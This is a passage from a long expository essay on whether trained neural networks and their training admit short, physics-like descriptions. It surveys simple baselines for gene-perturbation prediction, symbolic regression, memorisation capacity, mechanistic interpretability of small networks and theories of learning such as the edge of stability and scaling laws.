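when the person means to move in direction $\theta$, where $b_i$ and $k_i$ are constants. To estimate the movement, one draws an arrow for each cell in its favourite direction, makes it longer the more the cell fires above $b_i$, and adds up the arrows. It is easy to see what will go wrong without calculating anything. If too many of the recorded cells favour the left, for example, the estimate will lean left. Neuroscientists no longer believe the method's assumptions, but it worked for nearly three decades, partly because users' brains corrected for its bias. Later methods predict better, and in Chirimuuta's view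 the most accurate ones help scientists understand less. She argues that there is a trade-off between the two.

In a talk at a machine-learning workshop, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, the psychologist Yarkoni disputed the view that the networks are so mysterious, calling it "both surprising and troubling". It surprised him because the people who hold it often know an enormous amount about the systems they study, and troubled him because, if they are right, there is little reason to hope that anyone will ever know what the networks have learned. He recommended asking less about what information a network contains and more about its architecture and algorithms.

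AlphaFold partly supports his view. Its designers can explain, in terms anyone can understand, that related sequences help because amino acids that touch tend to change together. That explains why the method works but not why a particular sequence folds as it does, and most biologists who complain that AlphaFold is opaque mean that it lacks the second explanation.

In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues recommend drawing distinctions of this sort before arguing about whether a network that predicts the activity of brain cells is explanatory. These philosophers and neuroscientists include Carl Craver, who denied that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations explained the nerve impulse. The group thinks one should specify which phenomenon the network is supposed to explain, which of its features are supposed to match the real system, and who needs to understand it. They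 also point out that both a network's workings and how they correspond to the brain can be hard to understand.

A model can predict orbits accurately without learning a consistent law of gravitation. Keyon Vafa and colleagues recently trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to give the force on each planet, the results made no sense, and according to an essay in The Transmitter, the law of gravitation they implied differed from one part of the data to another. Newton's law also covers rockets, with no further training. A network could be trained on rockets too, so the essay goes too far in concluding that such a model could never send one to the moon.

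### Gene activity and simple baselines

If understanding always traded off against prediction, the larger model would at least predict better. Biologists have recently been able to check this. They can now raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in a cell and measure how thousands of other genes respond. There are far too many combinations of genes to test, so several groups have trained large networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the response.

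Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with methods that they had made as simple as possible. They first used data on human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The simple rival used only the single genes and assumed that their effects add:

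$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0 ,$$

where $y$ is the logarithm of a gene's activity and $y_0$ is its value in untreated cells. If raising gene A doubles another gene's activity and raising gene B triples it, the formula predicts that raising both will multiply it by six. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

The formula can't predict interactions, the cases where two genes together have an effect one wouldn't expect from their separate effects. There were 5,035 of these among 124,000 measurements, or about 4 per cent. None of the networks predicted them better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and when they did, they were right even more rarely.

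Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested some of the models on genes whose changes were not in the training data. None consistently beat a small linear model, or even the average response to all the other changes. Only a linear model first trained on similar experiments in another type of cell consistently beat the other methods. Their comparison was limited to four datasets, all from cancer cells, and they mostly ran the models with default settings, though they asked the models' developers to check the code.

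Later papers have found much the same. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets, and in *The Delta Gap* (2026) a trivial linear method beat every deep model tested on one large dataset. The replies mostly come from researchers presenting a new model. *STRAND* (2026) reports that, on one measure of how well predictions tell different gene changes apart, a linear model scored 5.0, no better than chance, while its own model scored between 7.11 and 7.23. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) claims to beat several simple methods but concedes that adding the effects remains competitive. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out", because the best method can depend on the measure.

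The additive formula does well because most of the effects roughly add up, as they do in Fisher's theory of height. But this isn't evidence that cells have a short theory, because the formula doesn't explain the 4 per cent of cases that don't fit, and those are often the ones biologists care about. A model that predicts effects may also be little help in identifying causes. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a test of the reverse problem, which was to identify the gene that had produced a given response. Models designed to predict responses did little better than chance.

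AlphaFold had better training data than the gene models and faced a harder test. It trained on about 170,000 protein structures and could draw on a vast record of evolution, and its makers had to beat serious rivals in a blind contest. The gene models had a few hundred relevant experiments to learn from, and the simple methods they were first compared with were often too easy to beat. One of these, a linear model used by developers, seems to have predicted no change for any new gene.

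### Searching for formulas

A computer can also search for a short formula directly. Symbolic regression starts with variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots, and combines them into many candidate formulas. It scores each by its error on the data plus a penalty for length. Most programs then keep the best candidates, change them slightly or swap parts between them, and score them again.

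Johannes Kepler's law of planetary motion shows how this works. In the table, $a$ is a planet's average distance from the sun, with the earth's distance as 1, and $T$ is the length of its year in earth years.

| Planet | $a$ | $T$ | $a\sqrt a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
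| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 11.868 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 29.452 |

The shortest candidate, $T=a$, makes Saturn's year 68 per cent too short. Multiplying by another $a$ gives $T=a^2$, which makes the year about three times its true length. Replacing the second $a$ with its square root gives $T=a\sqrt a$, which is right to about a tenth of a per cent for all six planets. A polynomial with six constants can match the table exactly, so the program would choose it if there were no penalty for length. But for Uranus, at a distance of 19.19, the polynomial gives a year of about minus 600 Earth years, while $a\sqrt a$ gives 84.1, close to the true figure of 84.0.

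The method can also extract a formula from a neural network. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of data on the motion of the sun, planets and larger moons, and then used symbolic regression on the forces the network had learned. The result was Newton's law of gravitation. The network also had to learn the masses of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues got nonsense when they tried something similar with their transformer. One likely reason for the difference is that Lemos and his colleagues had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into their network, so it could only represent motion as the result of forces between pairs of bodies.

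One of those colleagues was Miles Cranmer, who also wrote a popular program for symbolic regression. Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), notes that it is still hard to turn neural networks' predictions into tidy equations. The number of possible formulas also grows very fast with their length. Symbolic regression is therefore most useful where a short formula exists and someone already has a good idea of which quantities belong in it.

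Language models may be able to suggest those quantities. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026) discusses how AI is changing the way scientists build and interpret models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay and supports the researchers through its AI for Science grants, so it has a commercial interest in whether language models can do this. According to a Russian summary, *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели* (2026), the researchers divide the work into building a model, fitting its constants and interpreting the result.

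AI has made the most progress with fitting models to data. For the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a computer can run the model about 100,000 times with different constants and train a neural network to infer the constants from the results. The network can then estimate the constants for a new experiment in seconds. It gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best set, which is useful because different sets of constants can fit the same recording but lead to different predictions.

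A language model builds a scientific model by proposing several sets of equations, writing code to simulate them, comparing the results with the data and revising the equations, with a preference for simpler ones that fit well. But researchers have mostly tried this on problems whose answers they already knew, and Macke and colleagues think there is too little evidence so far to say it can explain something new.

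They consider interpretation even harder because, as Breiman warned, a model can reproduce the data without having the right mechanism. They advise keeping a set of models that fit the data. If the models all predict the same result when an experimenter interferes with the system, scientists can rely on that prediction more, even if they don't know which model is right. If the models disagree, the disagreement shows what to measure next.

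## Whether a trained neural network has a short description

AlphaFold's designers can print out all its parameters and calculate every step between a sequence and a shape. In a sense that is a complete description of the network, but nobody can read the printout and explain briefly how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that this may never change for systems with broad abilities. Their argument has four premises:

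1. A system that is as good as people at a broad range of tasks needs a great deal of knowledge about the world.
2. Most of that knowledge is incompressible.
3. Any description that works as well as the system must contain that knowledge.
4. A description gives meaningful understanding only if it is compact.

If all four are true, nobody will meaningfully understand such a system by describing the finished network. The argument does not apply to the training recipe, because the recipe's code refers to the training examples without including their contents.

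Lillicrap and Kording use what adults know about balloons as an example of incompressible knowledge. Balloons are rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody could work out these facts from a few principles. People know roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a person may know megabytes about each.

They offer the conclusion as a conjecture. Someone may yet find what they call an "intermediate language", in which trained networks are easy to describe. Such a language would let people write a powerful network without training it.

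### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording explain compressibility with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but by their count a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. Go has more than $10^{10^{48}}$ possible games, and there are still $10^{1600}$ if one counts only games of 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each move. People have long tried to condense good Go play into instruction books, without much success. However many rules they write down, the rules they leave out would still improve their play a good deal.

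The number of possible games can't explain why Go is hard to compress, because Nim also has an astronomical number when its piles are large, and it has a short perfect strategy. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published a perfect strategy that fits in a sentence: the player writes the pile sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the player takes two counters from the pile of 3.

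Go is also compressible in Kolmogorov's sense. Its rules fit on a page, and a program that plays perfectly would be only slightly longer, since it could follow every possible game to the end and choose the best move, though it would take far too long to run. In 2017 DeepMind trained a network called AlphaGo Zero using only the rules and games against itself. Its weights are therefore the output of a fairly short program, provided that the program also generates its random numbers by a fixed rule. But nobody has a short account of how those weights determine its moves. In this respect Go resembles Rule 30, where the rule is short but there seems to be no quick way to compute the outcome.

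Facts about balloons are a different obstacle to a short description. No program could derive them from any set of rules, however long it ran, so a network that uses them has to store them.

### How much a network can store

How much stored facts matter depends on how many a network can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training language models on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject and an employer, all picked at random so that a network could not guess one from another. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. All five facts together take about 48 bits per person, and picking out the name takes roughly ten more. Allen-Zhu and Li then calculated from the models' accuracy how many bits they must have stored.

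Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. A network with ten million parameters could therefore store the facts about some 350,000 of these people. But training had to include each fact about 1,000 times to reach this level. After only 100 times, the network stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

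In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. A network that has memorised a string gives it a high probability, so anyone who has the network can encode the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised. As they trained on more strings, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

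These figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with its own small networks and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the range from earlier work. It uses the relation in reverse, estimating a language model's undisclosed size from the facts the model gets right.

A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter. A page of equations with 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character, so the model has room for about 670,000 such pages. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for 1.2 million. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7-billion-parameter model could store more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

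That is a capacity, and a particular network may hold less. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, only one part in eight of the training text was useful, and the network's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. It fell only by half when they put a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might show that a page comes from an encyclopedia. Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text and found that the networks filled up by memorising individual passages. Given more text, the networks memorised less about particular passages and got better at predicting new text. Developers may train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion words and word fragments, far more than it could memorise.

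The measurements support the second premise only in part. They show that a network can store an enormous list of facts, but the researchers had made those facts incompressible. Birthdays and balloons are probably also hard to compress. No one yet knows how much of a real language model's capacity goes to such things and how much goes to general patterns.

### Facts and machinery

The third premise is true of a replacement for the network, which must contain the birthdays to answer every question that the network can answer. An explanation may not have to contain them. Someone who has never seen a telephone directory can learn in a minute that it lists names alphabetically with a number beside each. They can then look up any number and predict that a misspelt name will be hard to find, without memorising any entries.

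A trained network might consist of a long list of facts and some short machinery for using them. In the two-part description that Kolmogorov suggested, the machinery would be the model and the facts would be the remaining bits. A large number of weights doesn't rule this out, because a network with many useless or redundant units can compute a simple function. Ruffini compares the complexity of the function a network computes with the length of the shortest program that specifies the network's layout and weights, and calls the ratio the network's efficiency, which can be very low for a network with so many unneeded units.

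Separating out the facts helps with balloons but not with Go, because a Go network has no facts about the world to set aside. Everything it learned in training is part of how it plays. It therefore has a short description only if the mechanism it uses to play is simple, and researchers can find that out only by examining the internal workings of networks.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-understood case is modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. If a clock has seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, then 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 hours past a full turn. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turned each number into a position on a circle and used trigonometry to combine the positions.

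On the seven-hour clock, each hour is a turn of about 51 degrees. The number 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. Together they make 463 degrees, which is a full turn and 103 degrees more, the position of 2. For each possible answer $c$, the network calculates a score that is highest when $c$ is at the right angle:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add and $p$ is the number of hours. The whole number $k$ is a frequency. With $k=2$, for instance, each hour counts as a turn of 103 degrees instead of 51. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 as one adds more frequencies.

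| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=1,2$ | $k=1,2,3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency gives the right answer, but only by a narrow margin. With 113 hours, the runner-up would score 0.998, so small errors could easily change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies.

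In the same year Andrey Gromov, a physicist, wrote down a formula for the weights of a simpler network that does this task. Its units square their input. For a frequency $w=2\pi k/p$, one unit calculates

$$\bigl(\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\psi)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are two arbitrary angles, and passes the result on to answer $c$ with the weight $\cos(wc+\phi+\psi)$. Multiplying out the square produces a term with $\cos(w(a+b)+\phi+\psi)$, which contains the sum we want, along with several unwanted terms. If many units have different values of $\phi$ and $\psi$, the unwanted terms cancel on average, and what remains is proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

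Gromov found that training produced weights of the same form. On a clock with 97 hours, each unit has 291 weights, and the formula replaces them with a frequency and two angles. The formula is like a law of physics. The angles come from the random start of training and are like initial conditions. For this one task, he also met Lillicrap and Kording's test for an intermediate language, because he could write a working network without training it.

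Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some networks take the midpoint between the two positions instead of adding the angles. The midpoint between 5 and 4 is at 231 degrees, half of 463, so its direction also determines the answer. They called this the pizza algorithm and the angle-adding method the clock. The pizza algorithm works less well than the clock when two numbers are almost opposite each other, as 1 and 5 are, because the midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle and its direction is hard to read. Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on its architecture. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which would make the short description more general and further removed from the weights.

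Even here, the network's middle layer was hard to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how this layer computes the products that the trigonometry needs. Zhong and colleagues described the layer in one of their networks by listing its output for every possible input, which is accurate but no shorter than the layer itself. The 2024 paper offers a shorter account for a network of that kind, in which the layer's units together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

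### Proofs as a measure of understanding

A short, persuasive explanation of a network can still be wrong. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. Running the network on every possible input would prove this without any understanding of how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that computation, so the length of the proof, counted in arithmetic operations, measures how much the explanation helps.

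They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers do this with attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the inputs. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. If the four numbers are 12, 41, 40 and 7, then 41 gets about 77 per cent of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies whatever has the most weight to its output.

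Checking all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion operations and shows that the networks are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. A second proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and calculates a bound for the rest. This takes about 34 million operations but guarantees only 95 per cent accuracy. The proofs that use the explanation of attention need about 2 million operations, and the best of them guarantees 70 per cent accuracy.

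Gross and colleagues found that the shorter proofs guarantee so much less because the explanation is incomplete. The pattern that favours larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in that part of the network. The remainder looks like noise and hardly affects the answers. But a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it doesn't explain, and these worst cases add up from one step to the next. In one version, a cruder treatment of the noise reduced the guarantee to 0.0003 per cent. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major problem for larger networks.

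*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values the method because it scores an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. A wrong explanation also will not support a good guarantee. But the method is strict, because the guarantee has to hold even in the worst case. A physicist who had to assume the worst possible arrangement of molecules couldn't prove the gas law for the air in a bicycle tyre, because the molecules might all be on one side. Part of the gap between 70 and 99.92 per cent may therefore come from requiring certainty rather than from a lack of understanding.

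### Networks with few connections

People had short algorithms for addition and for finding the largest number long before they had neural networks, so language is a harder test. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models easier to explain by changing how they trained them in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest networks. Each unit then had only a few connections to trace.

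They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it accurate enough. The remaining part, which they call a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit from an ordinary network that predicts code equally well.

In one task, the network has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, while another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The network could still do the task when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit at its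 average value, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Someone who knows this can predict a mistake without calculating anything. In a very long list the average will be low even if the list is nested, so the network should write one closing bracket too few. Gao and colleagues confirmed this and found that ordinary networks of similar ability make the same mistake. This is good evidence that the explanation is right, and the explanation meets de Regt's standard for an intelligible theory.

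A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one with the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained three circuits in detail, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how much of a sparse network one can describe without choosing the tasks first. They set a single weight to zero and looked for the places in a text where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked whether this repaired most of the damage.

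In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse networks, 37 per cent of the nonzero weights passed on text that the language model had seen, and 15 per cent still passed after repeated tests on new text. The second figure was 9.6 per cent for another sparse network, and 1.5 and 0.4 per cent for two ordinary ones. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights it leaves have no short description of this kind. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

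### Splitting up the weights

Because almost all networks in use are dense, meaning that most of their weights are not zero, other researchers look for simpler parts in a network after training. A single weight in a dense network usually contributes to many unrelated tasks, so the useful parts may be combinations of weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that looks for such combinations by minimising the length of the description, and tested it on toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version to a small language model with 67 million parameters.

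The weights between two layers form a grid of numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues write each grid as a sum of simple grids, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. An ordinary 768 by 768 grid contains 589,824 independent numbers, but a simple grid of that size can be described with 1,536. Their program adjusts the simple grids so that they add up to nearly the original weights and as few as possible are needed for any one prediction.

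The unneeded pieces must also be removable in any combination without changing the prediction. Otherwise, one could invent a separate piece for every sentence in the training data and assign it that sentence's answer. The resulting giant table would reproduce the network's behaviour on those sentences but have nothing to do with how the network works.

Bushnaq and colleagues split the network into about 10,000 active pieces, of which it used 205 on average at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable function, such as helping to choose between "his" and "her". The researchers changed how the network predicts emoticons by editing a single piece by hand.

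The description predicts less accurately than the original network. The network's average error is 2.71, about as uncertain as choosing among 15 equally likely next words. The description's error is 2.72 with all its pieces and 2.94 with only the pieces that the method marks as needed. An error of 2.94 is equivalent to choosing among 19 words, a level the original network had reached after 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly irrelevant pieces. The removals found by a brief search changed the predictions moderately, but those found by a longer search ruined them, so some of those pieces must matter.

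The description isn't shorter than the network, either. Each piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on which grids it belongs to, so 10,000 pieces take between 15 and 38 million. They replace about 28 million weights. The list of parts involved in any one prediction does get shorter, which can help, just as a mechanic may need to look at only a few parts of an engine to find a fault. Bushnaq and colleagues add that describing the weights briefly is only a stand-in for describing the calculation briefly, and that nobody has a good general measure of how simple a calculation is.

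### Beyond small tasks

A catalogue with one line about each of the 10,000 pieces would fill about 270 pages, and it would not explain how the pieces work together. For the network with 8 billion parameters, the catalogue would run to tens of thousands of pages if the number of pieces grew in proportion to the number of weights, which nobody has tested. That is far shorter than a list of the facts such a network could store, but still much too long for a person to keep in mind. A description of a language model's machinery may turn out to resemble the documentation of a very large piece of software, much longer than a page of equations but orderly enough to describe.

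People object that physicists study the cases that have short answers, and the same objection applies to the successes so far with neural networks. Addition, finding the largest number and closing quotation marks all had short descriptions before anyone trained a network to do them. To match the physicists' success with helium, researchers would have to extract a short method from a network for a task where people had no short method.

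Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a network that had learned chess by playing against itself. Four grandmasters got better at solving positions based on these ideas after studying example positions, without being given a short rule. People can evidently learn some of what a network has learned, though perhaps in the way the network did, from examples.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Lillicrap and Kording suggest that if this is so, researchers should look for a way to prove it. Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof that covers every kind of description, but researchers might prove a narrower claim, such as that no circuit with fewer than a million connections can match a given network on a given task. Even that may be as hard as proving that an ordinary calculation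 must take a long time.

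## Short mathematical laws of how neural networks learn

Even if Lillicrap and Kording are right about finished networks, short laws may still describe how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a physics-like theory of training is beginning to emerge, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. Researchers can record every weight at every step of training, which no biologist can do with a brain, so the difficulty is that training is complicated, not that anything about it is hidden. They offer five kinds of evidence:

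1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions.
2. Networks often become easier to analyse as their layers become infinitely wide or infinitely numerous.
3. A few overall quantities, such as the average error, follow simple formulas.
4. Theorists can work out how to adjust settings such as the learning rate when a network's size changes.
5. Networks with different designs and different training data often end up alike.

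The theory mostly describes averages over many weights or many examples, and what typically happens rather than the worst that could happen. It isn't meant to follow individual weights. It would therefore avoid the trouble Gross and colleagues had when they tried to prove how accurate their networks were.

### A network with an exact solution

Theorists of neural network training study the deep linear network, much as physicists study the hydrogen atom, because they can solve it. This network omits the fixed nonlinear function that normally follows each unit's sum. It can compute only what a single layer could, however many layers it has, so it is poorly suited to tasks such as recognising pictures. But its training is still complicated enough to be interesting, because the weights in successive layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found a closed-form solution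 for this training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

The smallest example has one input $x$, one hidden unit and one output. If the two weights are $a$ and $b$, the output is $abx$. Suppose that the right answer is $sx$. The error is then proportional to $(s-ab)^2$, and moving both weights downhill gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

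where $\tau$ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. As with three bodies, it helps to look for a quantity that stays constant. Here $a^2-b^2$ does, because both squares change at the same rate, and with only two unknowns one such quantity is enough. In the simplest case the weights start out equal. Their product $u=ab$ then obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u),$$

and if it starts at $u_0$, the solution is

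$$u(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/u_0-1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}} .$$

The same S-shaped curve describes a population that grows until it runs out of food. Learning is slow at first because each weight changes in proportion to the other, and both are small. It slows again at the end because little error is left to correct.

When a network has many inputs and outputs, the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data split into separate components, each with its own strength $s$. Saxe and his colleagues showed that if the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start in a suitable arrangement, the network learns each component along its own S-shaped curve, unaffected by the others. A component is half learned after a time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/u_0-1)$, so the network learns stronger components first. The table shows how much of two components the network has learned if both start at 0.001.

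| Time, in units of $\tau$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong component ($s=3$) | 12% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak component ($s=1$) | 0.7% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

At time 2 the network has almost finished learning the strong component and has barely started learning the weak one. If the data describe living things, the strong component might be the difference between animals and plants, and the weak one the difference between birds and fish. Saxe and colleagues note that infants also learn broad categories before narrow ones.

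They tested the formula on 32 imaginary items with 1,000 features each. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the formula's curves reasonably well, although it assumes more specific starting weights. A network with nonlinear units did too, but the researchers warn that this probably depends on the task. Theorists have since solved some nonlinear networks, each under its own assumptions, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that these solutions have not produced a general method.

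### Very wide networks

A gas is simpler to describe when it has very many molecules, and a neural network is similarly simpler to describe when it has very many units per layer. The network's behavior depends on how one keeps the output from growing with the number of units $n$.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of its $n$ units' contributions divided by $\sqrt n$. If training changes every unit's weights by a small amount $\delta$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about $n\delta/\sqrt n=\sqrt n\,\delta$. To change the output by 1, each unit therefore has to change by only about $1/\sqrt n$, which is tiny in a very wide network. Theorists call this lazy training, and they can solve it exactly in some cases. But the units still respond to the input much as they did at the random start, whereas units in most real networks learn to respond to useful features of the data.

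If one divides by $n$ instead, changing the output by 1 requires each unit to change by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the units do learn features. This case is much harder to solve, but it is useful in practice. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, and developers would have to search for it again at each size. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that with this second kind of scaling the best learning rate stays nearly the same, so developers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. The theory applies to infinite width, though, and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

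### The edge of stability

Gradient descent, the standard way to adjust weights, moves downhill in steps, and it overshoots if the steps are too long. Suppose that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is $\tfrac12cx^2$, where $x$ is a weight's distance from its best value and $c$ is the curvature. The slope is $cx$, so with a learning rate $\eta$, one step changes $x$ to

$$x-\eta cx=(1-\eta c)\,x .$$

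If the curvature $c$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the factor $1-\eta c$ is below $-1$, and each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and further from it. With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, the factor is $-0.8$, and after 20 steps the weight's distance from the minimum is about 1 per cent of what it was. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is $-1.2$, and after 20 steps the distance is 38 times what it was.

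The loss of a real network depends on all its weights at once and curves more in some directions than in others. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the largest curvature during training. One of their networks had roughly 650,000 weights and learned to classify 5,000 small pictures with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the curvature limit is 200. The curvature rose until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, as the calculation predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Even so, the loss kept falling, unevenly, while the curvature stayed close to 200. In another run, they reduced the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the curvature climbed again until it reached the new limit of 300.

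Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why the swings don't grow forever. The loss is like a valley whose walls get steeper in one direction along its floor. If $y$ is the position along the floor and $x$ the distance from it, the loss is roughly $f(y)+\tfrac12c(y)x^2$. When the swings make $x$ large, the second term dominates, and training moves the network along the valley to where the curvature $c(y)$ is smaller. There the swings die down, and the curvature starts to rise again.

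This is as close to a law of physics as anything in the subject, because anyone who knows the learning rate can predict the largest curvature of a surface in 650,000 dimensions without fitting any constants. The prediction also holds when the training method changes. Adding momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of the last, raises the limit by a known factor. Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature levelled off at the new value.

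But those experiments used all the training examples for every step, which hardly anyone does in practice. The usual method uses a small random batch for each step, and the curvature then doesn't settle at a fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still affect it. Nobody has fully explained why the curvature rises. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6 to more than 2,200.

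### Predicting the loss

For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls smoothly as networks get larger and train on more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and summed up the results in a formula,

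$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ should be the unpredictability of the text itself, which no network can remove. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite network and for finite training.

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of computation forces a choice between a larger network and more data. Kaplan's team had recommended using ten times the computation to train a network 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a network a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which they trained on more than four times as much text with about the same amount of computation. The table uses the best current estimates of the constants,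 $E=1.817$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.348$ and $\beta=0.366$.

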